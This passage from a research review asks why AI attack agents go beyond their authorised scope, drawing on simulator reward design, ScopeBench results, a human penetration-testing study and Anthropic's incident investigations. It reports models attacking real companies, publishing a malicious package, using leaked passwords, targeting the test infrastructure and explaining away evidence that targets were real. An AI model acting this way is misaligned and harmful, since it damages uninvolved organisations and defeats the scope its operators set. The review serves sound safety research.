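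*MiMo-V2.6* describes no check for side effects in the cybersecurity tasks, although Xiaomi checks for them in other kinds of work. In general office tasks, its graders look for unintended changes to unrelated files and databases. In many coding tasks, a grader ranks the successful attempts partly by whether they avoided effects outside the task. Models trained without this ranking increasingly made changes beyond the request, while models trained with it tended to stay within the request.

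### Term by term

| Term in simulators | Closest term for language models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a sensitive host | Reward for a flag, root access or a specified bug | Usually one machine or program |
| Value of every captured host | 15 points for each of eight flags | All the flags are targets |
| Reward for discovering hosts or facts | Points for valid commands or stolen logins | Often paid for activity, not information |
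| Action cost | Charge per turn, or bonus for few rounds or little time | Some apply only to successful attempts |
| Penalty for invalid actions | Penalty for malformed or failed commands | Very similar |
| Detection penalty | None | No alarm affects the reward |
| Negative value of a decoy | Penalty for submitting a wrong flag | Depends on the answer, not the host |
| Negative value of an out-of-scope host | None; Anthropic rewards stopping at an obstacle | Applies to whole tasks, not to each host |

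Xiaomi's training includes another form of action penalty. If enough attempts in a group succeed, it reduces the reward for successful ones that are much longer than the rest. The simulators have no equivalent to the rewards for matching an expert's command.

Language models can also be trained directly on simulator rewards. *Trident* (2026) trains a language model to write attack programs that run in simulators, including the fourth CAGE challenge. The model's reward combines signals from each simulator with general penalties, so if a simulator's scoring rewards spreading, the model could learn to write programs that spread.

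A penalty for needless break-ins would fit easily into GRPO. Suppose four attempts all capture the flag but break into 0, 0, 3 and 5 more hosts than necessary. If the only reward is 1 point for the flag, every advantage is zero. Subtracting 0.05 per extra host changes the rewards to 1, 1, 0.85 and 0.75. Subtracting their average of 0.90 gives advantages of +0.10, +0.10, −0.05 and −0.15, so training favours the direct attempts. The attempt with five extra hosts still scores far more than a failure. The penalty requires a practice network with more hosts than the task needs and a record of every host the model enters.

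## Do language-model attackers go beyond their target, and for the same reasons?

Language models have attacked machines and accounts that their instructions rule out, both in tests and in a few real incidents. The reasons are harder to establish, because most developers of commercial models publish little about their training rewards and because the models also respond to written instructions.

The available figures count runs that broke the stated scope, actions aimed at unauthorised machines, or hosts taken. They don't measure needless break-ins directly, because none compares the hosts taken with the smallest set that would have been enough to reach the target.

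### Goals that lie outside the scope

*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) gave models 30 web-security tasks that they could complete only by breaking the rules of the test. In one task, the model has an ordinary account on a helpdesk website and must check whether that account can read a code in a restricted ticket. The account can read the code only if the model first changes who owns the ticket, which the instructions forbid. The correct response is to make the permitted request, see it fail and stop.

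Eight models attempted each task three times without restrictions and six times with them. The restrictions came as a casual message in half of the restricted runs and as a formal list of rules in the other half. The 720 unrestricted runs measure ability, and the 1,440 restricted runs measure whether the model stays within scope.

Caldwell and colleagues graded the restricted runs in two ways. A script checked whether the model had submitted the flag, which proves a violation because the flag lies behind the boundary. But a model can cross the boundary without getting the flag, so another language model, Claude Sonnet 5, checked the runs that the script hadn't caught for forbidden actions. The script found 227 violations, and Claude Sonnet 5 reported 331 more.

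| Model | Tasks solved without restrictions | Verified violations | Estimated violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81% | 9.4% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71% | 32.2% | 66% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 68% | 23.3% | 57% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54% | 18.9% | 45% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54% | 13.3% | 35% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 44% | 20.0% | 39% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 12% | 4.4% | 24% |
| Trinity Large Thinking | 12% | 4.4% | 13% |

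The judge reported too many violations. An expert who labelled 100 of the same runs without seeing the judge's verdicts agreed with only 36 of the 50 violations it had reported, and found none that it had missed. Correcting for these false positives lowers the estimated range from 13–66% to about 4–62%.

The two weakest models had the lowest violation rates, partly because a model has to find a forbidden page before it can open it. Among the other six, ability was a poor predictor of violation rate. Opus 4.8 solved more tasks than Sonnet 4.6 but went out of scope less than half as often. Haiku 4.5 and GLM-5.2 solved the same share of tasks, but their violation rates differed by ten points.

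Caldwell and colleagues call these rates an upper bound because every task forces a choice between failing and breaking the rules. On most real tests, the model could also reach its goal by a permitted route. The argument is reasonable, but they haven't yet tested tasks that offer both a permitted route and one that breaks the rules.

The dead-end design also means that a model could break scope in every run and still have a surplus of zero, because crossing the boundary is necessary if the only route to the flag lies across it. Only two of the 30 tasks involve moving from one host to another. *ScopeBench* therefore shows how readily models go out of scope but provides little evidence about how many hosts they take.

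### Straying when there is permitted work to do

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, studied tests with plenty of permitted work. They paired 40 people by experience and gave each person eight hours on an identical company network, part of which was out of scope. One member of each pair could use Claude Code, a coding agent, running the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, while the other had no language model.

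| | With a model | Without a model |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of valid findings | 15.3 | 5.6 |
| People with findings on internal machines | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| People who went out of scope | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Total out-of-scope actions | 505 | 8 |

Four people accounted for 87% of the 505 actions, but the difference remains without them. Of the other 16 people with a model, 11 went out of scope, compared with two of their 16 partners. Running on its own under the same time limit, the model made 73 out-of-scope attempts and never got into the internal network.

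The out-of-scope actions are attempts, not break-ins, and a scan of a whole subnet counts as one attempt. A model also issues far more commands in eight hours than a person does, so the total would rise even if each command were no more likely to be out of scope. But out-of-scope actions rose about 63-fold while findings rose less than threefold, so the extra commands are unlikely to explain the whole increase.

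In one logged run, a participant asked the model to check connections to two authorised subnets, and the model found another subnet and tested it without being asked. In a different run, the model suggested an unauthorised network as a possible next step, and the participant chose it. The model treated the choice as permission and kept going even after identifying the network as outside the original scope. When a third participant forbade a similar proposal, the model didn't carry it out.

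A model can therefore go outside its scope even when it has permitted work to do. The 75% of people who strayed can't be compared with the *ScopeBench* rates, because a person was counted after a single forbidden action in eight hours.

Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, saw attackers stray when a defender opposed them. They put language-model attackers and defenders into practice networks, mostly using Claude Opus 4.6 for both. On one network, the attacker took over 11 of 13 hosts without a defender present. Against a defender running the same model, it took over six and needed about three times as long.

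While Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues were developing these tests, blocked attackers went after the exercise itself, targeting the cloud platform that hosted the network, the management network and the defender's own computer. The researchers had to forbid this explicitly in the prompt. In another experiment, the attacker found the defender's instructions on a computer they shared and used the passwords in them. The researchers don't report how often attackers did such things.

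The main tests can't show needless break-ins, because success on these networks meant taking over as many hosts as possible. On a second network, planned with 15 hosts, the attacker's best result was 16, because it had found machines that weren't on the plan and the score included them.

### Break-ins on real systems

In the most serious cases, seven test runs in all, four Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations. Each model had to capture a flag from a fictional target, and each prompt said the model had no internet access. But a setup mistake had left the connection open, and none of the prompts listed which systems were in scope.

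Opus 4.7 attacked its assigned target for most of the session without finding the flag, then discovered a real company with almost the same name and attacked that company instead. An internal research model lost its target when the test machine shut down after 24 hours. It scanned roughly 9,000 others and got into one company's system. An early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command to do so didn't work. It tried seven more times and eventually broke into an outside organisation's machine.

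Mythos 5 went beyond its target much earlier in its run. It published a malicious package in a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. One of those systems leaked a password, which Mythos 5 then used to enter a security company's database.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the three cases known in July as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. In September, after a longer investigation, Anthropic also blamed the models' behaviour. It identified biased reasoning, in which a model explains away evidence that a system is real, and recklessness, in which it pursues its task despite possible harm. It found no single root cause in training.

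According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, after the testers had deliberately given it access. So an accidental connection isn't necessary for this behaviour either.

### Do the causes found in simulators apply?

Simulated attackers break into extra hosts when they don't know where the target is. In the nine-host search described earlier, even the best attacker made four needless break-ins on average. To test whether a language model does this for the same reason, a researcher could run it twice on the same network and name the target host in only one of the prompts. If searching causes the extra break-ins, most of them should disappear when the prompt names the host.

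None of these studies made that comparison. Some of the incidents look like searches, since Anthropic had set no limits on where the models could look for the flag. But searching can't explain the violations in the helpdesk task, where the model already had the code's location, a restricted ticket. It also seems a poor explanation for attacks on strangers' servers, which had almost no chance of holding a fictional company's flag. A simulated attacker with a 100-point target and a 3-point action cost would leave such hosts alone, but with no action cost it would have reason to try them.

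The published training rewards for language models include no penalty for compromising extra hosts. That can explain why a model isn't deterred from going beyond its target, but not why it does so in the first place. Researchers could test the penalty's effect directly by training two copies of a model, only one of them with the penalty, and counting the hosts each compromises afterwards. These studies did not include that test. Putting the penalty in the prompt would be a poor substitute, because that would test how well the model follows instructions.

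Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. It penalised unnecessary clarifying questions in the version it released, which may have made that version more likely to attack machines outside its target. Asking which machines are in scope gathers information before an attack, as scanning does, and simulated attackers penalised too heavily for scanning break into more hosts blindly. We don't know whether the penalty had this effect on Mythos 5, and nobody was available to answer questions during the incident. Comparing the two versions can't isolate the penalty's effect, because the released version also trained without the tasks that reward a model for accepting failure.

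There is better evidence that it matters whether training rewards only success. Anthropic has changed the reward a model can get in training for cheating and for stopping. It gave nine Claude models a simulated exercise that they couldn't complete honestly. One was a variant of Opus 4.8 trained on tasks where cheating could be rewarded. It attacked a simulated copy of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in 38% of runs. The other eight models, including the ordinary Opus 4.8, never did.

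The opposite change was to train on a wider set of tasks that reward stopping at an obstacle. The version of Mythos 5 trained on them argued its way around constraints less than the released version.

Neither experiment changed the value of a host or counted hosts, and the second scored reasoning instead of attacks. The experiments show that training rewards can change how a model treats a boundary, but not how a particular reward affects the number of hosts it takes over.

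*ScopeBench* provides some evidence against a simple version of this explanation. In 46 runs, the model obtained the flag by a forbidden route but didn't submit it. Caldwell and colleagues report that the model repeatedly recognised it had gone out of scope and spent its remaining turns looking for a permitted solution. An attacker pursuing only the reward for the flag would have submitted it. An objective-only NASim agent cannot decline its points, because it receives them as soon as it captures the host.

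None of these studies tested curiosity bonuses or mentioned one in the training of the models it used. A researcher could compare models trained with and without such a bonus, or check whether a model keeps entering new machines after it has captured its flag. Anthropic found that the models in its incidents never stopped working on the assigned exercise, which doesn't look like curiosity. The study by Yu and colleagues offers a more ambiguous case, in which a model tested a newly discovered subnet. That could be curiosity, but an unexplored subnet is also a sensible place to look for a way further in.

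### Misreading, disbelief and persistence

Other explanations don't involve a reward for spreading. The model may have misread its scope, thought the setting was simulated, or kept going when it was blocked. To tell these explanations apart, Anthropic replayed parts of three incidents with small changes to what the model saw.

| Model | Change to the replayed run | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | None | Contacted the real company's system in 69% of replays |
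| Opus 4.7 | Record showing that the company was real | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | Notice from the system forbidding access | 23%, mostly just reading |
| Opus 4.7 | Operator's note forbidding access | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the system was real | No clear change in its actions |
| Mythos 5 | Plain statement that the host was on the public internet | Never used the original upload route, though 22% looked for a simulated one |
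| Mythos 5 | Reminder of the scope just before its next action | Stopped in 90% of replays |
| Mythos 5 | The same reminder three turns earlier | Stopped in 40% |
| Internal research model | Penalty-free way to end the task | Always stopped within four turns of losing its target |

Opus 4.7 fits the first explanation best. When asked during replays, it usually wrote that the company was real and that it had permission to attack. Evidence that access was forbidden made a difference, but evidence that the company was real did not. When the researchers asked who had given permission, it answered every time that nobody had. The model that treated a participant's choice as authorisation made a similar mistake.

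Unclear wording can't explain most of the *ScopeBench* violations. If it did, the formal list of rules should have reduced them, but the overall violation rates with the formal list and the casual message differed by only 0.4 percentage points. Individual models varied more, and Opus 4.8 broke the scope 11 points more often with the casual message, although 30 tasks are too few to be sure of an effect in a single model.

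Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation, though this stated belief doesn't explain its actions very well. If it sincerely thought so, its mistake was about the facts and its reward would matter less. But when Anthropic showed the results of its actions one at a time to other copies of the model, they judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly said so for about 1% of its actions. In replays from the point where it committed to its plan, signs of a real system raised the share of runs in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, yet it went ahead about as often as without them.

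On the other hand, Mythos 5 mostly backed off when it was told plainly that the host was real. Anthropic also tested models in simulated exercises with no permitted solution. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with about a third for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only in runs where they had correctly said that the setting was simulated. These rates are probably higher than a fixed test would produce, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour.

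The *ScopeBench* tasks also resemble a game, with flags to capture. Caldwell and colleagues point out that a model that recognises a test might behave more cautiously than usual or break the rules more readily, and their design can't show which.

Persistence fits the widest range of cases. The attackers in Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' tests attacked the exercise itself when they were blocked, and three of the four models in Anthropic's incidents left their assigned target only after failing to capture the flag there. In the replays, a reminder of the scope lost more than half its effect after the model had acted for three turns. A tester surveyed by Yu and colleagues described something similar over longer periods, saying that the model may lose track of its limits as the conversation grows and the software compresses it.

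The early version of Opus 4.6 was in much the same position as an agent in a standard NASim scenario, which can't stop early. A working exit might have prevented that break-in. The internal research model always took a penalty-free exit when Anthropic offered one soon after the target disappeared. When the exit was offered later, after the model had spent some time reasoning about whether the internet was real, the model took it in only 40% of replays.

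The reward explanation may also account for persistence. If training rewards a model for capturing flags and never for giving up, we would expect it to learn persistence. The variant of Opus 4.8 trained on exploitable rewards supports this reading. Anthropic's training records offer some evidence against it, at least for biased reasoning. Mild forms of such reasoning fell from 3.4% of Mythos 5's early training episodes to 2.0% of its late ones, which Anthropic takes to suggest that its tasks didn't directly reward the habit.

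Language-model attackers differ most clearly from simulator agents in how they respond to instructions. One note from the operator stopped Opus 4.7 in every replay, without any retraining. A NASim agent that has learned to take every host will do so regardless of the client's scope document, unless someone blocks the actions or retrains it with a different reward. But a language model can also repeat an instruction correctly and break it later. In one run that Yu and colleagues recorded, the model refused to test networks outside the authorised scope, and out-of-scope actions followed later in that run. They recommend enforcing the scope with software that checks each command against a list of authorised targets, which would work equally well on either kind of attacker.
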